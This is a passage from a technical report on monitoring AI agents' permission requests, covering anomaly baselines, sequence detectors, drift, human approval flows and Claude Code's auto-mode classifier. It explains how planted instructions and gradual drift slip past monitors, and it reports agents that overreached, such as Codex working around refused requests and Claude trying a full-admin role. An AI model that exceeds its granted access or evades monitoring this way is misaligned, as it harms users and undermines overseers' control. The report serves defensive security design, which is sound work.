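The baselines give the same result in this case, but they often won't. If the analyst had asked whether the October backup would restore properly, the request would fit her question even though it was new for the agent. If she had asked how many files were in a bucket and the agent had read billing data, the request would be routine for the agent but wouldn't fit her question.

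A request can be out of pattern without being high-impact or forbidden, such as the cost agent's first request to read the cloud provider's public price list. An agent that tests backups every night makes a high-impact request each time, but the request is normal for that agent. If company policy bars the cost agent from payroll data, the authorization server can refuse a payroll request without measuring how unusual it is.

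All of this depends on the agent having to request permissions. If it works with the analyst's own broad permissions, the company can only score its calls afterward, from the logs.

### Fixed rules and frequency counts

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, such as "hold any request from a reporting agent to read customer data". It works from the first day, and a reviewer can easily see why it held a request. But it misses unusual requests that its author didn't foresee. AWS argues that static rules designed for human activity can't keep up with agents, and that companies need baselines that adapt as agents change, such as those in a service it sells.

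A frequency model counts what the agent has asked for in the past and treats rare requests as suspicious. Suppose the cost agent has made 2,000 requests, of which 1,940 were to read billing data and 60 were to list stored files. The company recognizes 50 types of request in all, so 48 have never occurred. The model estimates the probability of a request of type *x* as

P(*x*) = (*n*(*x*) + 1) / (*N* + *K*)

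where *n*(*x*) is the number of past requests of that type, *N* is the total number of requests and *K* is the number of types. Adding one to each count, known as add-one smoothing, prevents the model from treating a new type of request as impossible. The model then converts the probability into surprisal, measured in bits:

surprisal(*x*) = −log₂ P(*x*)

| Request | Past requests | Probability | Surprisal |
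|---|---|---|---|
| Read billing data | 1,940 | 1,941 / 2,050 | 0.08 bits |
| List stored files | 60 | 61 / 2,050 | 5.07 bits |
| Read a backup | 0 | 1 / 2,050 | 11.00 bits |

An event with 11 bits of surprisal is about as unlikely as getting heads on 11 coin tosses in a row.

The score depends heavily on how the company defines a request type. If each type includes the filename, the request for each month's new billing file will look like the first of its type. If "read a stored file" is a single type, an agent that often reads harmless reports from storage can open a customer backup without raising its score.

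### Rare and risky are different

The model gives all 48 unseen types the same 11 bits, so it can't distinguish the backup from the public price list. The company could add a sensitivity rating, from 0 for public data to 3 for customer records, and multiply the two numbers. The ratings here are only illustrative:

| Request | Surprisal | Sensitivity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer backup | 11.00 | 3 | 33.0 |
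| List stored files | 5.07 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Read a billing file that contains customers' bank details | 0.08 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Read the public price list | 11.00 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication handles the backup and the price list well, but it ranks the bank details near the bottom because the agent reads billing files all the time. The request for bank details is risky even though it is common, and a thief who controlled the agent could make it without anyone checking.

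Adding surprisal and sensitivity instead of multiplying them would raise the score for the bank details, but the ranking would depend on how many bits the company thought a point of sensitivity was worth. It may be better to keep the two separate. The company could require a grant that names the file for anything rated 3, however common the request, and use surprisal only for data rated 1 or 2. It could allow the request for the price list and log it.

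### Checking the order of actions

Sequence models learn which steps normally follow others, so they can flag an unusual series of actions even when each action would look ordinary alone. Frequency models can miss such a series because they ignore the order of events.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe one that needs only the calls an agent makes to its tools, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning:

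1. The system reads records of normal runs and works out which tools usually come before others.
2. It splits each run into short units. If a medical agent analyses a patient's symptoms and then consults two departments, each department becomes a separate unit, because the agent could have consulted them in either order.
3. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurred. For example, knee pain or arm pain comes before a referral to orthopaedics.
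4. For a new run, the system checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, it checks whether the usual conditions hold.

For the cost agent, a normal unit might be reading the billing report and then listing the bucket whose costs rose. The third and fourth steps could catch an agent that read a report about backups and then listed the payroll bucket, even if it had listed that bucket before for good reasons. The system would also flag an agent that found a better way to answer the question, because nobody had recorded that method.

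### Comparing the request with the task

The last method gives a language model the analyst's question and the agent's request, and asks whether the question calls for the request. This method can work on an agent's first day, and can detect a routine request that is unrelated to the current task.

Wu and colleagues note that people's instructions often reveal what they would let an agent do, and that earlier researchers have used instructions to predict an agent's actions and detect departures from those predictions. They stress that any such inference must withstand manipulation, because agents handle data from sources that may be untrustworthy.

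The model should therefore get the user's question from the chat application's record. The agent's stated reason may be inaccurate or come from a planted instruction, and relying on it would mean checking the agent's request against the agent's own account. Even with the right question, the model's judgment can vary, especially if the user was vague, since a question like "Look into storage" could justify almost any request to read a stored file.

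### New agents

A new agent has no history, so *N* is 0 and every type of request has a probability of 1 in 50. Reading billing data and reading a customer backup would both score 5.6 bits. If the company investigated anything above 8 bits, the agent would need more than 206 requests on record before an unseen type could exceed that threshold.

The company can start with the history of agents doing the same task:

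P(*x*) = (*n*(*x*) + *m* · *q*(*x*)) / (*N* + *m*)

Here *q*(*x*) is the share of the other agents' requests that were of type *x*, and *m* sets how much weight their history gets. On the first day, when *N* is 0, the probability is *q*(*x*). If 95% of the other agents' requests were for billing data and 1 in 4,000 was for a backup, the new agent's request for billing data would score 0.07 bits and its request for a backup would score 12 bits.

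Comparing an agent with other agents works only if the others behave well. If a team built all of them from one template that makes them open backups unnecessarily, the comparison would make the fault look normal.

### Slow drift

A model that keeps learning from new requests can stop flagging ones it should flag. Suppose the cost agent reads a customer backup, nobody answers the alert, and the model adds the request to its counts. If this keeps happening, the second read scores 10 bits, but the ninth scores 7.8, which is below the 8-bit threshold. After eight unanswered alerts, the model no longer flags these reads.

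TraceAegis has a related weakness. By design, new data can add to the relationships it has learned but never remove any, so if a bad run gets into its training records, it will keep accepting the route that run took.

Drift is harder to notice when no single step looks wrong. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes capable agents that exceed their authorization while genuinely trying to do a good job, and distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples here apply them to the cost agent:

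| Type of drift | What expands | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data the agent accesses | It goes from file sizes to file contents |
| Tool | What the agent uses a tool for | It uses the billing export tool to copy customer lists |
| Scope | Whom or what the task affects | It goes from one team's storage to every team's |
| Time | How long the task lasts | It schedules a weekly check after a single question |

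The last kind could easily fool a frequency model, because a weekly check steadily builds up the history that makes it look routine.

One remedy is to add a request to the history only after a person has approved it. Another is to compare recent behaviour with a fixed earlier period. *MCPShield* (2026) does this for servers that provide agents with tools. A language model compares the two periods and rates the change from 1 to 5, looking for signs such as contact with a new internet address or reads of sensitive files. The model is told that a change is not malicious in itself, which is sensible because agents and their tools change constantly for legitimate reasons.

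### Planted instructions

An attack can stay within the agent's usual pattern of requests. Suppose the planted line in the billing document tells the agent to include customers' bank details in its summary. The agent needs only its usual billing access, so the request scores 0.08 bits, and it makes its calls in a normal order. Checks based on past requests or the order of calls would both miss the attack.

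Comparing the request with the task may not help either, since answering a question about costs requires billing data. The company would have to check what the agent puts in the summary and who receives it, which the permission request doesn't show.

If the instruction asks for something new, such as a customer backup, all the methods are more likely to flag the request. But a language model that reads the billing document to understand the task could be misled by the same instruction as the agent. Giving the model only the user's request would avoid that, but would cause false alarms on tasks like Alice's to-do list, where the legitimate steps appear only in the document.

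### Why most alerts are false

Out-of-scope requests are rare, which makes even an accurate detector frustrating to use. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a day and 20 of them are out of scope. A detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

precision = true alerts / all alerts = 18 / 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
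|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18 | About 100 | 15% |
| 0.018% | 18 | About 18 | 50% |

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take 85 hours of work a day, and those in the second about 10. The detector would still miss two out-of-scope requests every day. For half the alerts to be true, it could flag only about 1 in 5,500 legitimate requests.

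Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but usually misses more true cases. A second check on the flagged requests can do better. If it also caught 90% of the true cases and wrongly kept 10% of the false ones, the 1,018 alerts in the first row would fall to about 116, including 16 true cases. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both are likely to flag a legitimate but novel task.

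Cloud providers have started to sell this kind of sorting. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026) describes a feature of GuardDuty, its threat detection service, that examines an alert along with the past 90 days of related activity. The feature then assesses whether the threat is real and gives a confidence score. AWS presents it as a way to reduce alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many alerts that they stop examining each one properly.

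### What CatchBench measured

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can find permissions that an agent doesn't need. It collected 1,187 agent configurations, each with a description of a task or role and a list of the agent's capabilities. This comes closest to comparing a request with a task, except that the software judged the whole list before the agent did anything.

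They measured results with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of excess permissions that a method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that flags every permission has perfect recall, so its F1 can look respectable even though it has made no judgment at all. The researchers therefore used it as the minimum for other methods to beat. The table compares it with a combination of five fixed rules and with a language model, Llama-3.3-70B:

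| Source of the configurations | How the researchers identified excess permissions | Flag everything | Fixed rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two other language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | Two other language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| mcp | Two other language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | The source lists user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
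| sweagent | The agent didn't use the tool in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| synthetic | The researchers added them deliberately | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
| All sources | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

The fixed rules beat flagging everything on four sources and the language model did so on five, but the best scores are the least trustworthy. In the injecagent configurations, the tool the user needs always comes first, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest scored a perfect 1.000 without reading any names. The synthetic scores largely reflect how the researchers built the test, and the mcp result depends on one very large server, which the language model didn't score. On sweagent, an unused tool may still have been reasonable to provide.

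The researchers' best remaining evidence about the methods themselves comes from crewai and n8n. The margins there are real but modest, and the language models that supplied the answers agreed least on these two sources.

In the pooled results, the combined rules found 91% of the excess permissions, but only 51% of the permissions they flagged were excess. Since 43% of all the permissions in the collection were excess, the rules must have wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the permissions that agents needed. A narrower rule for privilege escalation, meaning ways for an agent to increase its own powers, was right 81% of the time but found only 1% of the excess permissions.

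In the storage company's example, 0.02% of requests are out of scope, compared with 43% of the permissions in CatchBench, so the same error rates would overwhelm the company's reviewers with false alarms. In their work on auditable claims, Zhao and colleagues reran the fixed rules and got identical output, but cautioned that their results do not show that the rules would find excess permissions in a new deployment.

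### Tests on what agents did

TraceAegis has stronger results on recorded actions. Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested it on two agents they built, one that directs patients to clinics and one that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each. The best F1 score was 0.965 for the clinic agent, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, and 0.936 for the purchasing agent, with GPT-OSS-120B.

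The published accuracy figures imply that each test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. For the clinic agent, the best version caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones, or 3.3%. If those rates held for 100,000 runs a day, of which 20 were abnormal, the system would catch 19 and raise about 3,300 false alerts.

A better F1 score can come with more false alarms. When the researchers simply asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge the purchasing agent's runs, it caught 227 of the 300 abnormal ones and wrongly flagged about 12 normal ones. With TraceAegis, it caught 280 and wrongly flagged about 21. F1 rose from 0.842 to 0.932, but a company with few real incidents would mostly notice that its false alerts had nearly doubled.

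The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's own system for finding software vulnerabilities, which normally tests a suspected flaw before writing its report. Staff acting as attackers hid instructions in a configuration file, and in one case the agent wrote the report before testing the flaw. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such changes to the normal sequence (94.3%), but this detection rate does not measure how often the system would interrupt legitimate work.

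CatchBench tests whether unusual behaviour is a sign of trouble. An off-the-shelf program for finding statistical outliers examined completed agent runs. It ranked a failed run as more unusual than a successful one 77% of the time for coding tasks, but only 56% of the time for airline and retail customer service, where chance would give 50%. A failed task isn't the same as an out-of-scope request, but a company shouldn't assume that its agents' most unusual runs are their worst.

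Other detectors with high scores need model access or labelled data that a company may not have. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), MindGuard detects poisoned tools with an average precision of 94–99%, but needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which many commercial providers don't expose. Another method detects up to 98% of silent failures from 16 features of a run, but must first be trained on labelled runs.

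### What Microsoft and AWS detect

Microsoft documents a service that establishes a baseline for each agent's normal activity and watches for departures from it. It covers agents that use Entra Agent ID, and another Microsoft page labels the agent detections as a preview. There are six kinds:

| Detection | What triggers it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets something it doesn't usually access | The agent's own history |
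| Sign-in spike | It signs in more often than usual | The agent's own history |
| Failed access attempt | It tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for | The company's access rules |
| Sign-in by a risky user | It acts for a user whose account may be compromised | The user's risk |
| Threat intelligence | Its activity matches a known attack pattern | Microsoft's information about attacks |
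| Confirmed compromise | An administrator reports that an attacker controls it | A person's decision |

None of these compares the agent's activity with that of other agents doing the same task, or with the user's question. They also concern sign-ins and access to services, so a cost agent that already uses a storage service might open its first customer backup without triggering any of them.

An administrator reviewing an alert can choose "Confirm safe", which marks it as a false positive and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, or "Dismiss risk", which closes it but lets the system flag similar activity again. If the analyst had a good reason to approve one backup read, dismissing the alert would be safer, because confirming it as safe could lead the system to treat backup reads as normal.

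Detection doesn't block anything until the company connects it to Conditional Access, the Microsoft feature that enforces access policies. The company can then block agents that reach a chosen level of risk. However, all six detections run offline, meaning after the activity, so they can't stop the first suspicious access.

AWS's nearest equivalent, GuardDuty AI Protection, came out in July 2026. Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) found that the AWS console still showed it as a preview that month. The service builds a baseline for each identity and each account, using log data it collects through its own channel. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, the account owner can't change that channel's settings, which makes it harder for a careless or dishonest team to switch off the log collection.

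The baseline describes how an identity calls AI models, not which permissions an agent requests. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists features such as the model, the type of call and the network address. GuardDuty can raise alerts for unusual calls, for unusually large volumes of text that could run up costs, and for prompts that try to override a model's instructions. AWS rates all three low severity by default. The alert for unusual calls could reveal a thief who used the cost agent's credentials to call a new model from a new address. None of the three would directly address a case where the agent called its usual model and then read a customer backup.

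### Cutting access after a grant

A signal that an agent is suspicious may reach the authorization server only after the server has issued a token. Microsoft's Conditional Access can deny the agent's next token request, but a token that a service has already accepted may keep working until it expires.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) lets one system warn others about changes like this. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of the messages, including one that reports that a session is no longer valid. In the storage example, the process might run like this:

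1. A detector flags the agent's backup reads, and the company's identity service decides to end the agent's session.
2. The identity service sends a signed message to every service that has subscribed to its warnings.
3. The storage gateway checks the signature and finds the session that the message refers to.
4. The gateway applies its own policy, which might be to refuse further calls or to require a new approval.

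Kasselman and colleagues include SSF among the existing standards that agents should use. Their draft also has a layer for observation and remediation, which changes an agent's permissions based on its behaviour. The company therefore keeps reviewing the agent's authorization after it issues the token.

Speed determines how much this helps. Suppose the agent has credentials that last an hour and copies one backup a minute. If the detector takes ten minutes and the message takes one, the agent will have copied about 11 backups instead of 60. If the detector takes two hours, the credentials will already have expired and the agent will have copied all 60. Kasselman and colleagues point out that short-lived credentials are an alternative to explicit revocation, and they work even when no detector notices the problem.

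The message also has to identify the right session. If it names only the analyst, the gateway might cut off her own work along with the agent's. To stop only the suspicious task, the gateway needs a token that identifies both the analyst and the agent, as well as a task identifier that the gateway has recorded.

Every service also has to support the signal. A company whose storage service can't receive CAEP messages would need its own program to convert them into something the service can enforce, such as a rule that denies access to the agent's role. The agent can keep reading stored data until that rule takes effect.

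## Sending a flagged request to a person for approval

If the authorization server has a risk score before it issues a token, it can prevent an access instead of cutting it short. Asking a person is only one of its options. It could work through these questions in order and give the first response that applies:

| Question | Response if the answer is yes | The cost agent's request to read a backup |
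|---|---|---|
| Does company policy forbid the access? | Refuse | No |
| Would less access do the job? | Grant something narrower or shorter | Yes, a list of file sizes would answer the analyst's question |
| Could somebody else be using the analyst's session? | Require a fresh sign-in, then continue down the list | No sign of it |
| Is the data highly sensitive, the action hard to undo, or the request unusual for data that isn't public? | Ask a person | Yes, the file contains customer records |
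| None of these | Allow and log | Not reached |

The server resolves the backup request at the second question. If the agent can't yet list the bucket, the server grants permission to list it instead of the read permission the agent asked for. If the agent already has list permission, the server refuses the read and directs the agent to list the bucket instead. Nobody has to stop work to decide, which is a good reason to look for a narrower grant before asking a person.

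The agent may reply that the list doesn't show whether the file is compressed. The smallest useful grant is now access to the first megabyte of one file, for perhaps ten minutes. That megabyte could still contain customer records, so the server sends the request to a person and holds it until they decide.

Asking the analyst to sign in again wouldn't help much here. It would confirm that she is at her keyboard, but if the agent is following an instruction planted in a billing document, she would sign in as usual and the agent would keep following it.

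### Asking through a separate channel

Under the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues, when access needs explicit confirmation, the authorization server must decline the request or get additional authorization from the user. A click in the agent's own window isn't enough by itself. One good reason for this rule is that the agent's software controls the window, so a hijacked agent could describe one file and request another, or report a click that never happened.

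The draft suggests using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol that the OpenID Foundation finished in 2021. In the storage example, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends a request straight to the authorization server, bypassing the analyst's browser. It proves its own identity, names the permission it wants, and gives exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as her email address.
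2. The server checks the request and replies with an identifier that is too long to guess. The agent has no token yet.
3. The server contacts the analyst separately, for example through an app on her phone, and she approves or denies the request there.
4. The agent learns the result by checking with the server repeatedly ("poll"), by waiting for a notice and then collecting the token ("ping"), or by receiving the token directly ("push").
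5. If she refuses or doesn't answer in time, the server issues no token.

Leaving out the agent's proof of identity, the first message might contain:

```
scope=openid backups.read
login_hint=analyst@example.com
binding_message=K7QF
requested_expiry=300
```

Ping Identity already sells this in PingOne, its cloud identity service, and documents it in *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*. The advice on using it for agents is still a draft.

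CIBA's designers had other uses in mind, such as a call-centre worker identifying a caller, a bank teller identifying a customer, and a shopper approving a payment by phone. The `binding_message` lets the user confirm that two screens refer to the same request, and its value in the specification's sample request is `W4SCT`. An analyst who saw only that code would know that something needed her approval, but not what.

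ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires requests for identity details to include a message that states the purpose in readable words. That is more helpful, but the requester supplies the message, so an agent's message would be another stated reason with the same weaknesses. The authorization server could write a more reliable description from the permission itself. CIBA allows extra parameters, so the request could include `authorization_details` that name the file.

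Someone who knew the analyst's email address could also flood her phone with requests until she approved one. CIBA has an optional defence, a secret code that the requesting software must obtain from her each time and must not store. But the specification suggests waiving the code for software that has already established a secure session with the user. That would probably include the cost agent, so the code wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from sending her repeated requests.

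Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their advice. CIBA requires the requesting software to start the process, so it fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task. For example, the cost agent might pass the job to the storage agent, and the storage service might then require a person to approve the read. The service can't start the CIBA request itself, and the agent that can identify the analyst may be two steps away. Kasselman and colleagues leave this problem to future design work. Rosomakho's draft, in which a client takes a service's challenge to the authorization server, might solve part of it.

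### What the approver should see

The approver needs enough information to disagree with the agent, and most of it should come from somewhere else:

| What to show | For the backup request | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | "Why did storage spending rise in October?" | The chat application |
| The exact access | Read the first 1 MB of `october-31.dump`, for ten minutes | The authorization server |
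| What could go wrong | The file contains customer records, and nobody can recall a leaked copy | The company's sensitivity ratings |
| Why the server is asking | The agent's first such request in 2,000 | The detector |
| The agent's stated reason | "The list shows only sizes" | The agent, clearly labelled as its claim |
| Earlier refusals | None | The authorization server's log |

The wording of a request could easily decide whether the person approves it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only permissions than other kinds, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Opening a customer backup is read-only but gives access to sensitive data, so someone might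 quickly approve a request to "read one file" but refuse the same request if it said "read customer records".

The analyst is the obvious person to ask whether her question requires the backup, but someone else may need to decide whether the company should use customer data to answer it. For highly sensitive files, the company could also require approval from whoever is responsible for the customer database. Under CIBA, the authorization server contacts the user the agent wants a token for, so it would have to arrange this second approval separately.

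If nobody answers, the server should refuse the request. CIBA lets the agent suggest how long its request should stay open, and five minutes might suit an analyst waiting at her desk. An agent that works overnight could finish what its existing access allows, report what it left out and ask again in the morning. The server should then reassess the request, because the file or the task may have changed.

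### Recording refusals and repeated requests

The trail needs a record of every request that the server sent to a person, whatever the answer. If the analyst had refused, it might contain:

```json
{"event_id": "dec-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": "req-1",
 "timestamp": "09:03:10", "type": "approval_decision",
 "asked": "analyst", "decision": "refused",
 "applies_to": "contents of any file in customer-db-backups",
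 "valid_until": "end of task",
 "screen_ref": "approvals/dec-1",
 "earlier_requests": 0}
```

These fields are illustrative too. `screen_ref` points to a copy of what she saw. An auditor would need that copy to check that her answer covered the exact action. The `decision` field should distinguish a refusal from a timeout, because a timeout may only mean that the analyst never saw the request.

The `applies_to` field addresses a problem that a practitioner described to Salerno and colleagues. The practitioner refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the analyst refused only the October file, the agent could open September's,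 or restore the October backup to a new database and read it there.

Repeated requests matter because each one gives a tired approver another chance to say yes. If an approver wrongly accepts a request with probability *p* each time, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* identical requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, five attempts raise the chance to 41%. The server can prevent this by linking repeated requests, showing the approver the earlier refusals, and blocking the request for the rest of the task after the second refusal.

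### How carefully people check

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% to unexpected requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so actual approval habits may be worse.

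Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% that the company reported earlier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would.

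In the earlier example, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate produced 1,018 alerts a day, 18 of them true. If the company's reviewers did no better than testers who had already seen 50 prompts, they would stop about one of the 18.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. For 44 participants, a language model reviewed the actions first and passed on only ten, including all seven that overreached. These participants still approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. For example, 18 of the 44 let the agent read recent bank transactions, which it had requested for a trip budget. So a detector can flag the right requests and still give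 little protection if the person approves them.

Yan's participants stopped far more than Anthropic's testers. They saw fewer prompts, and the prompts used plain-language descriptions instead of commands. But the people and tasks also differed, so the two studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

Hasty approvals also weaken a safeguard against drift. A company that adds a request to an agent's normal history only after someone approves it assumes that the person meant to approve it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

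### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded by having software make most of the decisions. In auto mode, a language model called the classifier checks Claude Code's actions before they run, except when Claude Code uses tools that only read or search files. The classifier would still check most cloud reads, because they usually go through a shell command or an outside tool.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about anything flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. Adding this material made the classifier worse at spotting actions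 that went too far.

Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company | Missed 12% at first, and 7% after improvements |

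The first three rows come from the original announcement and the last two from August 2026. The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach, but it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It might, for example, take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A classifier could similarly misread the analyst's question as permission for the agent to open the backups.

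In one case, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the person had approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and its other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people weren't assigned to a mode at random and may have used the two for different work.

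Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none of the instructions succeeded. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, planted instructions succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs started in manual mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

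Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can't see into or control. Codex, for example, let users turn its reviewer on or off for a whole session, but not for individual tools. An audit trail can make the reviewer less opaque by recording whether a person or a classifier allowed each action, the classifier's version, and what information it had. Otherwise an investigator could mistake an automatic decision for the analyst's approval.

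### One action at a time, or a batch

Suppose the cost agent wants to check the compression of 12 monthly backups. The server could ask the analyst about each file, or ask her once to approve a batch with strict limits:

- read the first 1 MB of each of the 12 listed files
- finish by 09:30
- send nothing outside the company.

Anything else would need a new request.

Asking for approval of each file lets the approver consider what has just happened. If the agent read a planted instruction after the third file, the approver would have nine more chances to notice that something had changed. But she would also have seen nearly the same prompt several times, and Anthropic's experiment suggests she would be paying less attention. Approving all 12 files as a batch takes one decision and shows her the whole job, but a wrong decision exposes 12 files instead of one.

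Anthropic's usage data gives some support to batching requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but they may have rejected many as bad engineering, so it doesn't show that they would catch 39% of dangerous plans. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Jieyu Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end. A long job might therefore work best split into a few batches, with a pause between them.

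However, people who make some decisions in advance don't necessarily take more care with the rest. Another 35 of Yan's participants set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories such as spending money and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But these participants blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action individually.

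Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because someone approved them when asked. Overly generous rules weren't the main cause, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after the original random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Rules for whole categories are also much looser than a batch of 12 named files.

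A batch approval also has to be easy to cancel, because the permission stays in effect after the person grants it. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research systems they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission. They also couldn't find a way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to permanently withdraw its access to a folder.

For the backups, a batch seems better for reading the 12 small samples, since the analyst can see every file on the list and the agent can read at most 12 MB. The server should request separate approval before the agent downloads a whole backup, sends data outside the company, deletes anything or gains new privileges. It should also request separate approval whenever the agent can't name the files in advance, because the analyst would be approving a search whose results neither she nor the agent had seen.
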